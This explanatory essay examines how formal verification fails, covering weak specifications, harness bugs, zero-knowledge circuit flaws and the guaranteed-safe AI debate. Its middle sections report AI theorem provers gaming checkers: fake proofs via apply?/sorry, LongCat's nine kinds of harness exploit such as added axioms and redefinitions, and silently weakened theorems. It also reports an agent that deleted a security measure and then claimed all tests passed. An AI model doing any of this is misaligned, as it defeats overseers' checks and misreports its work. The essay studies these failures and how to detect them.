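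C₁ = P₁ ⊕ K and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ K, so C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂.

Here ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. An attacker who can guess the content of one packet, P₁, can therefore work out P₂ without learning the key. The 2005 proof did not require a device to install each key only once, and its model did not cover installation. This error in both the specification and the world model went unnoticed for twelve years.

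The main lean-zip theorem is weaker than it looks for a similar reason. A compressor and decompressor that both returned every file unchanged would satisfy it. Lean-zip's developers did not write such a program, and they also proved results about the compression format. But a customer who asked an AI system only for a proof of the round-trip theorem could receive a program that saves no space.

Fonseca and colleagues suggest looking for such gaps with a tool that damages a verified program, for example by deleting a statement, and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification probably doesn't require whatever the statement did. For three IronFleet functions, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to disable the removal of duplicates in a way that still passed verification. The test can't reveal a requirement that developers forgot in both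 the specification and the code, as the designers of the Wi-Fi handshake did.

### Build tools that reported success

All three tool bugs in the 2017 study were outside the part of the verifier that checks proofs. IronFleet's build program, NuBuild, ran the verifier and read its output. If the underlying prover crashed, the verifier first printed the number of errors it had found, which could be zero, and then reported the crash on a second line. NuBuild read only the first line, so it passed every program, including one that asserted a falsehood, which it then built.

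The researchers discovered the fault in NuBuild when the prover that came with IronFleet kept crashing because someone had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. In the remaining bug, interrupting the verifier halfway through produced a message that the files had passed. These are harness errors. Running a deliberately false program through the tools before each release would have exposed the NuBuild fault.

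### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, verification took so much work that few people would verify a trivial property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, wrote machine-checked proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data into a library to check for crashes. Claude and its supervisors turned these tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), there are 239 test programs, and the theorem proved for each states that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes, not just the sample a fuzz test would try.

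The world model is a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a formal description of how Linux responds. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their length at about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a typical program of 18,000 instructions. Nobody will read them, so the earlier doubts about Rocq's kernel matter more here than they did for a proof that a team spent years writing.

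A decompression library could return the wrong data and still satisfy the theorems, as long as it didn't crash. The theorems cover only the functions that the fuzz tests call, and they don't cover programs that run several threads at once. They also don't cover the processors in most servers and laptops, for which the compiler produces different machine code. Some of the proofs apply only to versions that Claude had repaired, so people who haven't installed the repair don't have the guarantee.

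OpenNET reports that trying to prove even this narrow property exposed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. For one library, the Linux kernel's version of zlib, Claude also proved that the code follows the published standard for the format, which is a much stronger specification than "does not crash".

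Work has begun on the missing x86 processors, which most PCs use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program on x86. Like Anthropic's proofs, it concerns the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on a correct compiler. But x86 instructions are harder to describe formally than RISC-V ones, which leaves more room for errors in the description.

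Keles (2026) objects in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that the trusted part is still huge, since it includes the descriptions of both the processor and Linux. Keles would like people to name the properties they proved instead of calling software "formally verified". When experts took years over each proof, their reputations and reviewers gave readers some reason to think the property was worth having, but a proof that Claude produces in an afternoon comes with no such assurance.

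### Where a false proof can steal money

The developers in these examples wanted their proofs to be correct. Blockchain companies use cryptographic proofs to decide who may move money, so they have to deal with provers who may not want their proofs to be correct.

In a zero-knowledge proof system, a prover convinces a verifier that a computation was correct without revealing the private data behind it. The statement to be proved is written as a circuit, which is a list of equations over a finite set of numbers. The prover has to show that it knows values that satisfy every equation, and a short program checks the proof. As in guaranteed-safe AI, the verifier relies on this check and doesn't need to trust the prover.

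A missing equation is a weak specification, and developers can easily miss one. Suppose that a circuit has to establish that X is not zero. It can only add and multiply, so the prover supplies another number H, and the circuit requires

X · H = 1.

The equation has no solution for H when X is zero. If the developer writes code that calculates H but forgets to include the equation, everything still works for an honest prover. But a dishonest prover can use X = 0, and the verifier will correctly accept a proof of the weaker statement, which lacks the equation.

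Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 141 vulnerabilities in such systems from 2018 to 2024. Of these, 99 (70%) were in the circuits, and in 95 of those the equations were not strict enough. Another 23 (16%) were in the backend, which includes the prover and the initial setup as well as the verifier, so the verifier accounted for at most 16%. The remaining 19 were in the compilers that translate circuits and in the applications around them.

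Some of the backend faults came from errors in the published designs. In a group of bugs called "Frozen Heart", the papers that introduced the proof systems described them incompletely, which led programmers to implement them incorrectly. A user of such a system could write a correct circuit and still accept a forged proof.

Recent searches with AI have found more missing checks in the code that defines what provers must show. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes one that an AI auditor found in nine and a half hours, in a library for OpenVM, a system that proves that whole programs ran correctly. As a shortcut for checking a cryptographic equation, the library had the prover supply a scaling factor from a restricted set of numbers, but it didn't check that the factor was in that set. A prover could therefore choose a factor that solved the equation and "prove" any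 equality of this kind, even a false one. Digital signatures and other proofs rely on these equalities. OpenVM's own proving system was not at fault.

*Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) reports a similar fault in Miden, where an unchecked input would have let a prover forge signatures and steal funds. The auditors found it in a review before Miden's launch. They also had AI agents build a Lean model of Miden and prove 95 of its library procedures correct.

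Formally verifying these circuits is a sensible response, but the verification can also have gaps. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced that it and Nethermind had verified all 62 core instructions of SP1 Hypercube, another system for proving that programs ran correctly. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) examined the Lean files and counted 51 instructions with complete, correct proofs.

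Three of the other eleven had no theorem. Six had proofs that relied on `sorry`, and four of those six also used the wrong specification, comparing instructions that load two or four bytes with the rule for loading one byte. One theorem was vacuous because a copying mistake required the same table entry to be both 0 and 1. Once someone corrected the mistake, the intended theorem was easy to prove, and the instruction turned out to be correct.

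The eleventh instruction, JALR, had a bug. JALR should add two numbers, set the last binary digit of the sum to zero, and jump to that address, but SP1 did not set the digit to zero. The theorem about JALR assumed that the sum was a multiple of four, so the last digit was already zero and the omission made no difference. SP1 crashed on valid programs that broke this assumption, but it did not accept false proofs about them. The standard test suite for RISC-V processors exposed the bug, and Succinct fixed it.

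An AI agent found the vacuous theorem and the wrong specifications by listing each theorem's assumptions and conclusions and comparing them with the official description of the processor. Lean's kernel had worked correctly throughout.

### How far to trust the counts

No failure in this section began with a kernel accepting an invalid proof. In the 2017 study of distributed systems, most failures (11 of 16) came from wrong assumptions about the systems' surroundings. In zero-knowledge systems, weak statements were the largest group. This difference is expected, because distributed systems follow a published protocol but constantly deal with disks and networks, while circuits have little contact with the outside world and need a new statement for every application.

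The low numbers for checkers are partly a result of where people looked. Fonseca and colleagues excluded the core of the verifier from their study, along with the operating system and the hardware, so their count of zero there tells us almost nothing. The figures from Chaliasos and colleagues change a great deal with the source of the reports:

| Source of report | Circuit | Backend | Other | Total |
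|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security audits | 86 | 7 | 8 | 101 |
| Public disclosures | 10 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Projects' bug trackers | 3 | 11 | 10 | 24 |

Circuits account for 85% of the bugs from audits but 13% of those from bug trackers, where the backend accounts for almost half. A company that hires auditors probably wants them to examine the circuit it has just written, not the proof system it shares with others. The trackers have the opposite bias, since many belong to the shared tools. Most of the 141 bugs came from audits, so the overall figure of 70% for circuits is skewed upwards. A simple count also gives every bug equal weight, although a fault in a shared verifier can expose every application that uses it.

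The counts probably miss specification errors too. Csmith and the fuzzers detect crashes and conflicting outputs, and a forgotten requirement usually produces neither. The zero-knowledge survey left out mistakes in application logic that were unrelated to writing circuits. Including them would have raised the number of specification errors.

The counts are also weak evidence about deliberate cheating. The survey found no publicly disclosed malicious attack on a zero-knowledge system up to 2024, although one class of these systems had more than a billion dollars at stake. But these systems hide the prover's data, so a successful theft could be hard to detect. Many operators also accept proofs only from approved parties, so most people who might cheat had not yet had the chance.

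## When AI provers are rewarded for passing a check, which weakness do they use?

An AI prover cheats when it gets past the checking software without a real proof. During training it has many thousands of chances to do this, and its developers unknowingly reward it whenever it succeeds. Many provers learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes proofs, software accepts or rejects them, and training adjusts the model to write more proofs like the accepted ones. This process can produce cheating whether or not the model has anything like an intention to deceive.

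### How training finds a fault

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a typical training procedure. The developers trained one version of their prover on about 3,800 formal statements. The model wrote 24 proofs of each statement, or about 91,000 proofs in one pass through the statements. Each proof's reward depended on its format and on whether it compiled in Lean.

Many training methods compare each proof with the model's other attempts at the same statement. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), for example, subtracts the average reward. If a proof earns 1 for passing and 0 for failing, then

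score = reward − average reward of all attempts at that statement.

A positive score makes similar proofs more likely, and a negative score makes them less likely. Suppose that one of 24 attempts passes, and only because the check has a fault. The average reward is 1/24, so the fake proof scores 1 − 1/24, or about 0.96. If 12 honest proofs had also passed, the average would have been 13/24, and the fake proof would have scored only 0.46. Training therefore reinforces a fake proof about twice as strongly on a problem the model can't solve honestly as on one it solves honestly half the time. The benchmarks also contain a fair number of false statements, for which only fake proofs can pass.

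A trick can also work on thousands of statements, while a good mathematical idea usually helps with only a few, so the rewards for the trick add up faster.

Honest users seldom run into these faults because they stop when a proof looks wrong. Training continues past such proofs and makes far more attempts. A trick that a model writes once in 10,000 attempts would turn up about nine times in 91,000 proofs, and more often after each reward. One written once in a billion attempts would probably never turn up by chance. Training should therefore find simple faults in the scripts long before it finds a kernel bug that requires an elaborate malformed declaration, unless the model has already learned about such bugs or can work them out.

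### DeepSeek's missing warning

On 30 April 2025, Jiang (2025) posted about a new prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek on the Lean community's chat server, in the discussion *DeepSeek-Prover V2*. The prover had apparently solved a record 49 problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark based on a university mathematics competition. The next day, Wang Jingting noticed that two example proofs in the appendix of DeepSeek's report seemed to prove almost nothing. Both relied on a command called `apply?`.

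People use `apply?` while drafting a proof to search the library for a theorem that would complete the current step. If the command finds none, it lists suggestions and fills the gap with `sorry`, and Lean warns that the proof is incomplete. A person then replaces the command with a real argument, but DeepSeek's prover left it in.

Lean 4.9, the version DeepSeek used, sometimes failed to give the warning. Auguste Poiroux ran a third suspicious proof, from DeepSeek's published solutions to miniF2F, in Lean 4.9 and 4.18, and only 4.18 gave the warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace the fault to an interaction between the automatic `sorry` and a mismatch in universe levels, and say it was fixed in Lean 4.20. They count at least three fake proofs, one for miniF2F and two for PutnamBench, the latter two written by the model's smaller, 7-billion-parameter version.

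A simple test of the checking software could easily have missed this fault. The warning appeared as it should when Pietro Monticone used `apply?` to "prove" False directly in Lean 4.9, and was missing only in more complicated proofs.

Jason Rute thought that an AI system had probably found and exploited a bug in Lean. He at first called it a soundness bug, but withdrew the term after Patrick Massot objected that a soundness bug is a fault in the kernel. Massot thought the main fault was in DeepSeek's pipeline, which never checked that the kernel had accepted the proof.

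A related fault supports Massot's classification. In a pre-release of Lean 4.19, Lean's command for listing axioms reported none for a broken proof of False. But when Deming Xu tried to use the result in a second theorem, the kernel returned an error because it could not find the result. Thomas Zhu thought DeepSeek's prover had probably not exploited this fault, because DeepSeek didn't seem to use the command. By the definitions used here, the `apply?` case is a harness error, although a bug in Lean's user interface made it possible.

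The direct effect on DeepSeek's miniF2F results was small. Only one of the published proofs contained `apply?`, which Zhu estimated was worth 0.4 percentage points on the validation set. Rute wondered why the model hadn't used the command everywhere, since the command seemed able to prove anything. One likely reason is that the warning was missing only in some circumstances. Leni Aniva suggested another, that DeepSeek hadn't trained the model for long enough.

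### An audit of every accepted proof

The 7-billion-parameter model was still producing such proofs more than a year later. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) compared two ways of getting proofs from existing provers without further training. In one, the model makes a fixed number of independent attempts. In the other, it also proposes intermediate steps in ordinary language, and a search procedure directs more attempts to the steps whose proofs compile or that a second copy of the model rates highly.

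Vamshi and Yang then asked Lean to list the axioms behind every proof that had compiled, and rejected any that depended on `sorry`. These are the results for DeepSeek's model on PutnamBench's 659 problems:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
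| Search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Quadrupling the computation for independent attempts produced one more real solution and four more fake ones. The search found more of both. Fakes made up 31% to 44% of the apparent solutions in each of the four rows, so the search doesn't seem to favour fakes, and Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the extra ones to it. Each row comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

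The same audit found no fake proofs from two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. It also found none from DeepSeek's model on miniF2F or on two physics benchmarks. The problem therefore depends on both the model and the kind of mathematics. Vamshi and Yang suggest that DeepSeek's model produced no fake physics proofs because it doesn't know formal physics well enough to build the context in which the trick works.

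They used the Kimina Lean Server, a program for checking many proofs in parallel, which scans for `sorry`. The server flagged one of the fake proofs in DeepSeek's appendix in 2025, but in 2026 a later release, running a different version of Lean, passed the proofs that the audit rejected. Scanning for `sorry` is less reliable than checking what a theorem depends on.

### LongCat's sudden improvement

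Cheating remained occasional in DeepSeek's case, but *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a case in which it became dominant. The Chinese company Meituan was training a 560-billion-parameter prover when, around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the share of proofs that passed jumped. The developers found that the model was exploiting gaps in widely used open-source checking software.

The software checked that each file compiled and that the target theorem still had the right wording. It let the model change everything else in the file, because a prover needs to add lemmas and import parts of the library. The developers sorted the cheats into nine types. Some proofs added an absurd axiom or a contradictory assumption. Others redefined a concept in the theorem, changed how Lean read the notation, or made Lean stop before it reached the theorem.

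The developers wrote a stricter check that parses each file and compares its structure with the original problem. They went back to step 80 and resumed training with the new check. They then tested both versions of the model on 1,024 training problems:

- **The cheating model (step 100)** passed the old checks on 97.6% of the problems, but the new check on only 27.9%.
- **The retrained model (step 96)** passed the old checks on 68.6% and the new check on 48.7%.

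The repair lowered the apparent success rate but increased the number of problems the model actually solved from 286 to 499. An exploitable check therefore harms the prover as well as the customer, because training teaches the model tricks instead of mathematics.

Retraining did not fully stop the cheating. The new check rejected 203 (29%) of the retrained model's proofs that had passed the old checks. Some of these may have been harmless proofs that broke a strict rule. But the developers had resumed training from a point when cheating was rising quickly, so the model may have kept some of that behavior.

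Their selection of training problems could also have encouraged cheating. They used problems that the model solved only some of the time, since it learns little from those it always or never solves. If the check is reliable, this selection removes false statements, because the model can never prove them. But if the check accepts some invalid proofs, the model occasionally "proves" a false statement, which then looks like a hard but solvable problem.

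All of this counts as harness error, though some of the tricks resemble specification errors. Suppose the warehouse robot's prover redefined "contact" in its own file so that contact could never occur. The kernel would correctly accept a proof of the now trivially true theorem, much as it would if the company had written a bad definition. But the company's definition was fine, and the error was in the script that let the prover replace it.

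This matters because harness errors are often easy to repair. Comparator, described earlier, should reject the types of cheat listed above. It is also sounder than LongCat's method because it checks the compiled result, whereas LongCat's method searches the source text for known tricks and could miss a new one. Training requires checking a huge number of proofs quickly, which probably explains why developers have relied on lighter checks.

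Benchmark authors often publish a problem as a theorem whose proof is `sorry`, and Lean then lets later code cite that theorem as if somebody had proved it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors instead use the keyword `proof_wanted`, which states a theorem without letting later code cite it.

### Proofs of an easier problem

A prover can also produce a valid proof of something easier than the problem it was given. An, Ye and colleagues saw this while building a system that writes ordinary-language proofs for research problems (*QED*, 2026). The underlying models, which included versions of Claude and GPT, sometimes changed "for some" to "for all" or the reverse, added a stronger assumption, weakened the conclusion, or proved a special case and presented it as the whole theorem. An and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking but don't report how often it happened.

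Their remedy was a separate AI verifier that compares the problem in the proof with the original word by word before other checks begin. In one configuration, QED's verifiers accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts in the relevant fields agreed with all 17. That is encouraging, but with only 17 cases, the true rate of wrong acceptances could be as high as about 16%.

QED has no kernel, so the case doesn't fit neatly into any of the three classes. The kind of error depends on how precisely people have stated the target. If the target had been a fixed Lean statement, a script could have compared it with what the prover submitted, and missing the change would have been a harness error. When the problem is stated only in words, no exact comparison is possible, so a changed problem is closer to a specification error.

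The clearest example of a specification error is the weak version of Erdős problem 124 mentioned earlier, which Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved. The statement was already weak when Aristotle received it, and Aristotle didn't change it or exploit any fault in the software.

### Why are most known cases harness errors?

The LongCat and DeepSeek cases were harness errors, and so were all the fakes in the later audit. QED's altered problems are closest to specification errors, and Aristotle's solution clearly involved one. None of these cases depended on a kernel bug. This suggests that choosing between the checker and the specification leaves out the harness, which provers have exploited most.

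The evidence comes from fewer independent cases than it seems to. The audit found a trick that people had already caught the same model using in 2025, so the harness errors come from only two provers. Those two produced hundreds of fake proofs between them, and counting each fake separately would exaggerate the evidence.

Harness errors are also the easiest to detect. A developer can run a stricter check on the same files and see which ones fail, as Meituan did and as Vamshi and Yang did. A proof of a weak statement passes every such check, and nobody calls it cheating unless they notice the statement is weak. A proof that exploited an unknown kernel bug would also pass. Some kernel and specification cases may therefore be missing from the record.

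Training also tends to find the simplest faults first, so harness errors may dominate simply because developers haven't yet removed them.

### Do stricter harnesses push provers towards weak statements?

If someone other than the prover sets the statement, a stricter harness gives the prover no new way to weaken it. The prover still benefits from existing weaknesses, since weak statements are often easier to prove, but it does so by writing valid proofs. Removing fake proofs makes weak statements a larger share of the remaining errors.

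The danger is greater when a model writes both the statement and the proof. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested this setup on 303 logical reasoning problems. Two models had to translate each problem into Lean and prove the answer, so they could have made the proof easier by translating the problem wrongly. The study found no systematic exploitation. The models' definite answers were right 94% to 98% of the time, and most of the wrong answers came with faithful translations.

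Separating translation and proof didn't solve the problem either, because it moved the unfaithful translations to a different part of the process, where a valid proof could hide them. The study also found that existing detection methods miss some kinds of unfaithful translation.

The study tested finished models, so its result is reassuring about how these models behave by default, but it doesn't show what would happen if they were rewarded over many rounds for proving statements they had written themselves. That kind of training would favour easy statements for the same reason that LongCat's training favoured fake proofs.

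Developers usually try to prevent this by also rewarding faithful translation, which they need a way to measure. Meituan used two AI judges to compare each formal statement with the original problem, and kept only the statements that passed. On seven benchmarks, LongCat-Flash-Prover then produced an acceptable translation for 97% to 100% of problems, given up to eight attempts. But Meituan measured this with the same kind of check it had used to select the training data. If the judges don't notice when a certain kind of condition is missing, the model can learn to leave it out and still score 100%.

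There is no good evidence yet that stricter harnesses drive provers towards weak statements, but there is good reason to expect it wherever the prover influences the statement and its reward depends on an imperfect judge. Having people write the statement, and giving the prover a copy it can't change, removes the incentive to weaken it.

### Have AI provers exploited bugs in Lean unprompted?

In his post *Riemann con leche* (3 December 2026), Breitner calls the fear that AI agents might prefer exploiting a bug to writing a proof "theoretical". He had not seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to, only "publicity stunts" in which people made an agent look sneaky.

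The earlier cases contradict Breitner only if he meant bugs anywhere in Lean, not just in its kernel. LongCat's developers did not ask their model to cheat, but most of its tricks used features that Lean provides on purpose. DeepSeek's model benefited from a missing warning, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe as a bug in Lean, so on the broader reading DeepSeek's prover is a counterexample from 2025.

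The Collatz "disproof" may be another example. But the Lean Language Reference credits Ramana Kumar with discovering the bug, and it is hard to tell how much of the idea came from the AI model or what Kumar asked it to do.

Max and Thomas suggest that some of the kernel bugs OpenAI reported first appeared when a model cheated during training, but the public account describes a deliberate search for at least the first group of bugs. OpenAI could confirm or rule out the suggestion from its training records, but outsiders can't. Breitner's remark is good evidence about what someone who works on Lean has heard about, but much weaker evidence about what happens inside AI companies.

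No later counterexample seems to be public, but Breitner wrote only two days before this was written. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that raises their reward. This became more plausible for kernels in 2026, when models found kernel bugs after people asked them to look. As developers close the simple gaps in their harnesses, a kernel bug also becomes one of the few remaining ways to earn a reward for a false theorem.

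If a prover exploited a kernel bug on every problem, its pass rate would rise suddenly, as LongCat's did, and developers would notice. The pass rate would not reveal the bug if the prover used it on only one problem in a thousand. Developers could test for such rare exploits by mixing in statements they know to be false. Any accepted proof of one would expose a fault in the kernel or the harness. The test would not reveal a weak statement, because a weak statement can be true.

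### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Another approach is to remove the situations that lead to cheating. Suppose a programming task asks for a list in ascending order, but one of its tests expects descending order. A program that follows the instructions will fail that test, so an AI agent rewarded for passing all the tests can earn the reward only by ignoring the instructions, rewriting the test, or adding a special case that returns the expected answer.

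*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) presents a tool that looks for such conflicts before an agent starts work. One AI agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean program that computes the intended result. A second agent translates the tests into Lean. A third connects the two, and Lean's kernel checks whether they conflict. In the sorting example, the specification would turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, while the translated test would require 3, 2, 1. The kernel can confirm by direct computation that these lists differ.

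Biyani and Dvijotham tried the tool on tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, after changing the tests to contradict the task descriptions. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 81% of these tasks. In one example, an agent deleted a security measure despite instructions to preserve it, then reported that all the tests passed.

Running on GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard produced a machine-checked certificate of conflict for 51.1% of the altered tasks. It wrongly reported no conflict for 8.1%, compared with 39.8% for an AI judge that gave no proof. Part of this difference arises because SpecGuard can decline to answer, as it did on about 35% of the tasks. It also raised more false alarms than the judge, on 6.0% of the unaltered tasks compared with 2.3%. SpecGuard's detection rate was highest with Claude Fable 5, at 72.8%, which includes conflicts it found by running the specification without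 obtaining a certificate.

Like other formal proofs, the certificates can be correct proofs of a badly translated statement. The kernel had presumably accepted such a proof in 8 (13%) of the 60 certificates that the researchers examined. The other 52 represented the task and its tests faithfully. The tool also did less well on conflicts that nobody had planted. It flagged 9 of the 22 that the researchers collected from real software projects, and produced certificates for 8 of those 9.

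A similar filter would be useful for AI provers. The automated checks that Ammanamanchi and colleagues built can already identify some false statements, and developers could remove those before training. The instructions for one of LongCat-Flash-Prover's modes also allow it to declare a theorem unprovable and forbid it to introduce false lemmas to force a contradiction.

SpecGuard can't detect a test that is too weak. Suppose the only test for a sorting program checks that the output has the same length as the input. A program that returns the list unsorted passes, but so does a correct program, so there is no conflict for SpecGuard to find.

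## Why might specifications of physical safety be weak, and can they be strengthened?

Formal statements in mathematics can err by demanding too much or too little, but critics of guaranteed-safe AI expect specifications of physical safety to err mostly by demanding too little.

Specifications of physical safety may be weak partly because daily use tends to reveal excessive requirements but not missing ones. If the warehouse company required its robot to stay ten metres away from everyone, the robot would rarely finish a delivery, and the company would relax the rule within a day. If the company forgot a hazard, the robot would work well until the hazard injured someone.

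### How a hazard goes missing

The robot's specification limits its speed when it touches a person, but doesn't stop it from parking in front of a fire exit. The world model includes the floor plan, so the company could have added a rule against this in one line. The omission is a specification error because nobody thought of the rule. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes the computer scientist Tom Dietterich's objection that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require a perfect measure of one's own ignorance.

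People also replace "harm" with something they can measure. The company chose speed, and faster collisions usually hurt more. But if the robot traps a worker against a shelf and keeps pushing, it can crush the worker at zero speed while the theorem still holds.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the position paper that set out the framework, warns that such substitutes become less reliable under optimization, an effect known as Goodhart's law. An AI planner that has to deliver as many crates as possible might find that the rule lets it push through a crowd at 0.49 m/s. The paper requires that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, so that it gains nothing by pursuing the measure further. This removes some of the optimization pressure, but the planner still gains by making more deliveries, which may take it to the edge of what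 the specification allows.

A third cause is that engineers leave out what they can't prove. The company would like a theorem that the robot never injures anyone, but its engineers may manage only one about collisions between a single robot on a level floor and a person who stands still. Leaving out other injuries weakens the specification, while assuming a level floor and a motionless person simplifies the world model. All of these restrictions are easy to lose when a manager shortens the result to "proved safe".

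Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying safety for the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can formally define what it means for a robot's camera to recognise every person, but "the robot does not hit people" is easier to write down. The proof then needs the world model to include an assumption about how often the camera misses someone, which the company can at least test.

Finally, the world model may omit a way the robot could cause harm. Workers who learn that the robot always stops may start stepping in front of it with less and less time for it to stop. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same concern about people who drive near self-driving cars. A model based on the robot's first week would not include this change. The robot might also trigger an unknown bug in a goods lift's software by sending it a routine status message. Even the specification "nobody is ever injured" would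 not help, because a model without the lift cannot include injuries the lift causes.

This suggests that we can tell the two kinds of error apart by checking whether the accident can happen in the model. If it can and the specification permits it, the specification is wrong. If it can't, the model is wrong, and rewording the specification won't reveal the problem.

### Has the framework only moved the problem?

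In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular Python testing tool Hypothesis, describes gaps between the properties people care about, the specification, the program and reality. A proof can connect the program to the specification. But he argues that developers using the guaranteed-safe framework must still convince everyone that the world model is close enough to the real world, so the gap to reality remains and "you've just moved it around a bit". He likes formal verification and wants it in a mixed approach, but would rather developers spent the time listing threats and assessing them directly.

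Andrew Dickson makes a similar argument using the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to check the design of a computer system that guided the landing. Dickson points out that this check established nothing about the landing itself, and didn't even rule out a failure caused by a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

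Dickson also argues that a physical model needs detailed data about a system's starting state, which people often can't collect. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a sound model needs only reliable limits, such as the minimum friction assumed for the damp floor, not exact values. This is a good answer where engineers know such limits, as they may for a floor or a motor, but it is less helpful where they don't know which quantities matter.

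The two sides also disagree about what the framework promises. Dickson says that most advocates expect proofs of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe replies that the position paper allows the specification itself to include probabilities of harm. Dickson's description fits the position paper less well than an earlier paper by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, which argues that even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible.

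Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for a proof that relies on an imperfect model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 288,000 steps in an eight-hour shift. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 75% chance of a safe shift. If ε is one in a billion, the guaranteed chance is 99.97% for one shift but about 93% for 250 shifts. The real risk may be much lower, because most errors in a model don't injure anyone. But the company would struggle to show that ε is as low as one in a billion, because a month of 30 shifts without an error contains fewer than 9 million steps.

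Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right that proof does nothing to close the gap between the model and the world. Moving the problem can still be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. People can then test the assumptions, and the company can reuse the model for its next robot. This is a reason to prefer the framework to one with hidden assumptions, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are true.

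### Why adversaries matter to both sides

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only proof can protect people against powerful adversaries. If future inputs resemble the tests, testing can give a reasonable estimate of how often a system will fail. But an attacker looks for the rare input that the testers missed, and a capable AI system may be much better at finding it than they were. A proof can cover every action available to a defined class of attacker. Omohundro therefore argues that a complex system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe, and that powerful AI systems will probably find the flaw.

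Omohundro also appeals to Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms, and concludes that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety exists. But this holds only if its safety follows from the axioms. For example, if the robot is safe partly because all the workers wear steel-capped boots, and the axioms don't mention boots, there may be no proof that it is safe.

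Weak specifications are also more dangerous when the designer is an adversary. Omohundro gives the example of bridges, for which engineers have detailed building rules. A proof assistant could certify that an AI system's bridge design follows all of them. Critics answer that these rules work because the designer wants the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could search for a bridge that obeyed every rule but collapsed in a way the rules don't cover.

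Omohundro agrees that present engineering standards would not withstand such an adversary, and wants much stricter ones. Both sides therefore accept that powerful adversaries require better specifications, but they disagree about whether people can write them. Critics also complain that advocates cite simple, well-understood systems to argue that the method is feasible, but cite dangerous general-purpose AI to argue that it is needed.

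### The DNA synthesizer

A DNA synthesizer makes DNA with whatever sequence the customer orders. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that these machines should not run without a proof of safety, so that nobody could use AI to design and produce a deadly virus. The proposal has become the main test case for the dispute, partly because people have read it in at least three ways.

**Predicting harm** is the most ambitious reading. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the specification requires the machine to reject sequences that people could use to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that damage human health. The world model describes how molecular structures cause disease, and an AI system must verify that a sequence's risk is below a cautious limit.

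Hatfield-Dodds says that determining whether a genetic sequence is harmful would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and some of the calculations would involve quantum chemistry. Dickson argues that predicting the effects of a new virus precisely would mean simulating it inside a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A sequence can also cause harm without being a virus, for example if someone inserts it into a person's DNA.

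*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that safety doesn't require such precision. A virus can't infect people unless it can get into their cells, so the model could simulate whether any of the virus's proteins, paired with any protein on the surface of human cells, would let it in. The simulation would need to cover only a patch of the cell's surface about 100 nanometres in radius. The machine would refuse any sequence that might allow entry, including sequences for some useful gene therapies.

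The proposal adds a store of antibodies so that the machine can make some of the useful sequences it would otherwise refuse. It could make a sequence that might allow entry only if scientists already had an antibody to neutralise it. Public monitoring would look for the same sequences in the environment, and clinics could make the antibodies. The reply acknowledges that all this is beyond current technology.

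The cell-entry test is a good answer to the demand for a simulated body, but it narrows the specification. The original example covered toxic chemicals, which can kill without any virus entering a cell. A wheat disease could cause a famine without infecting anyone. The advocates replaced "harmful" with "able to enter a human cell" because the second property is easier to model, and critics expect this kind of narrowing.

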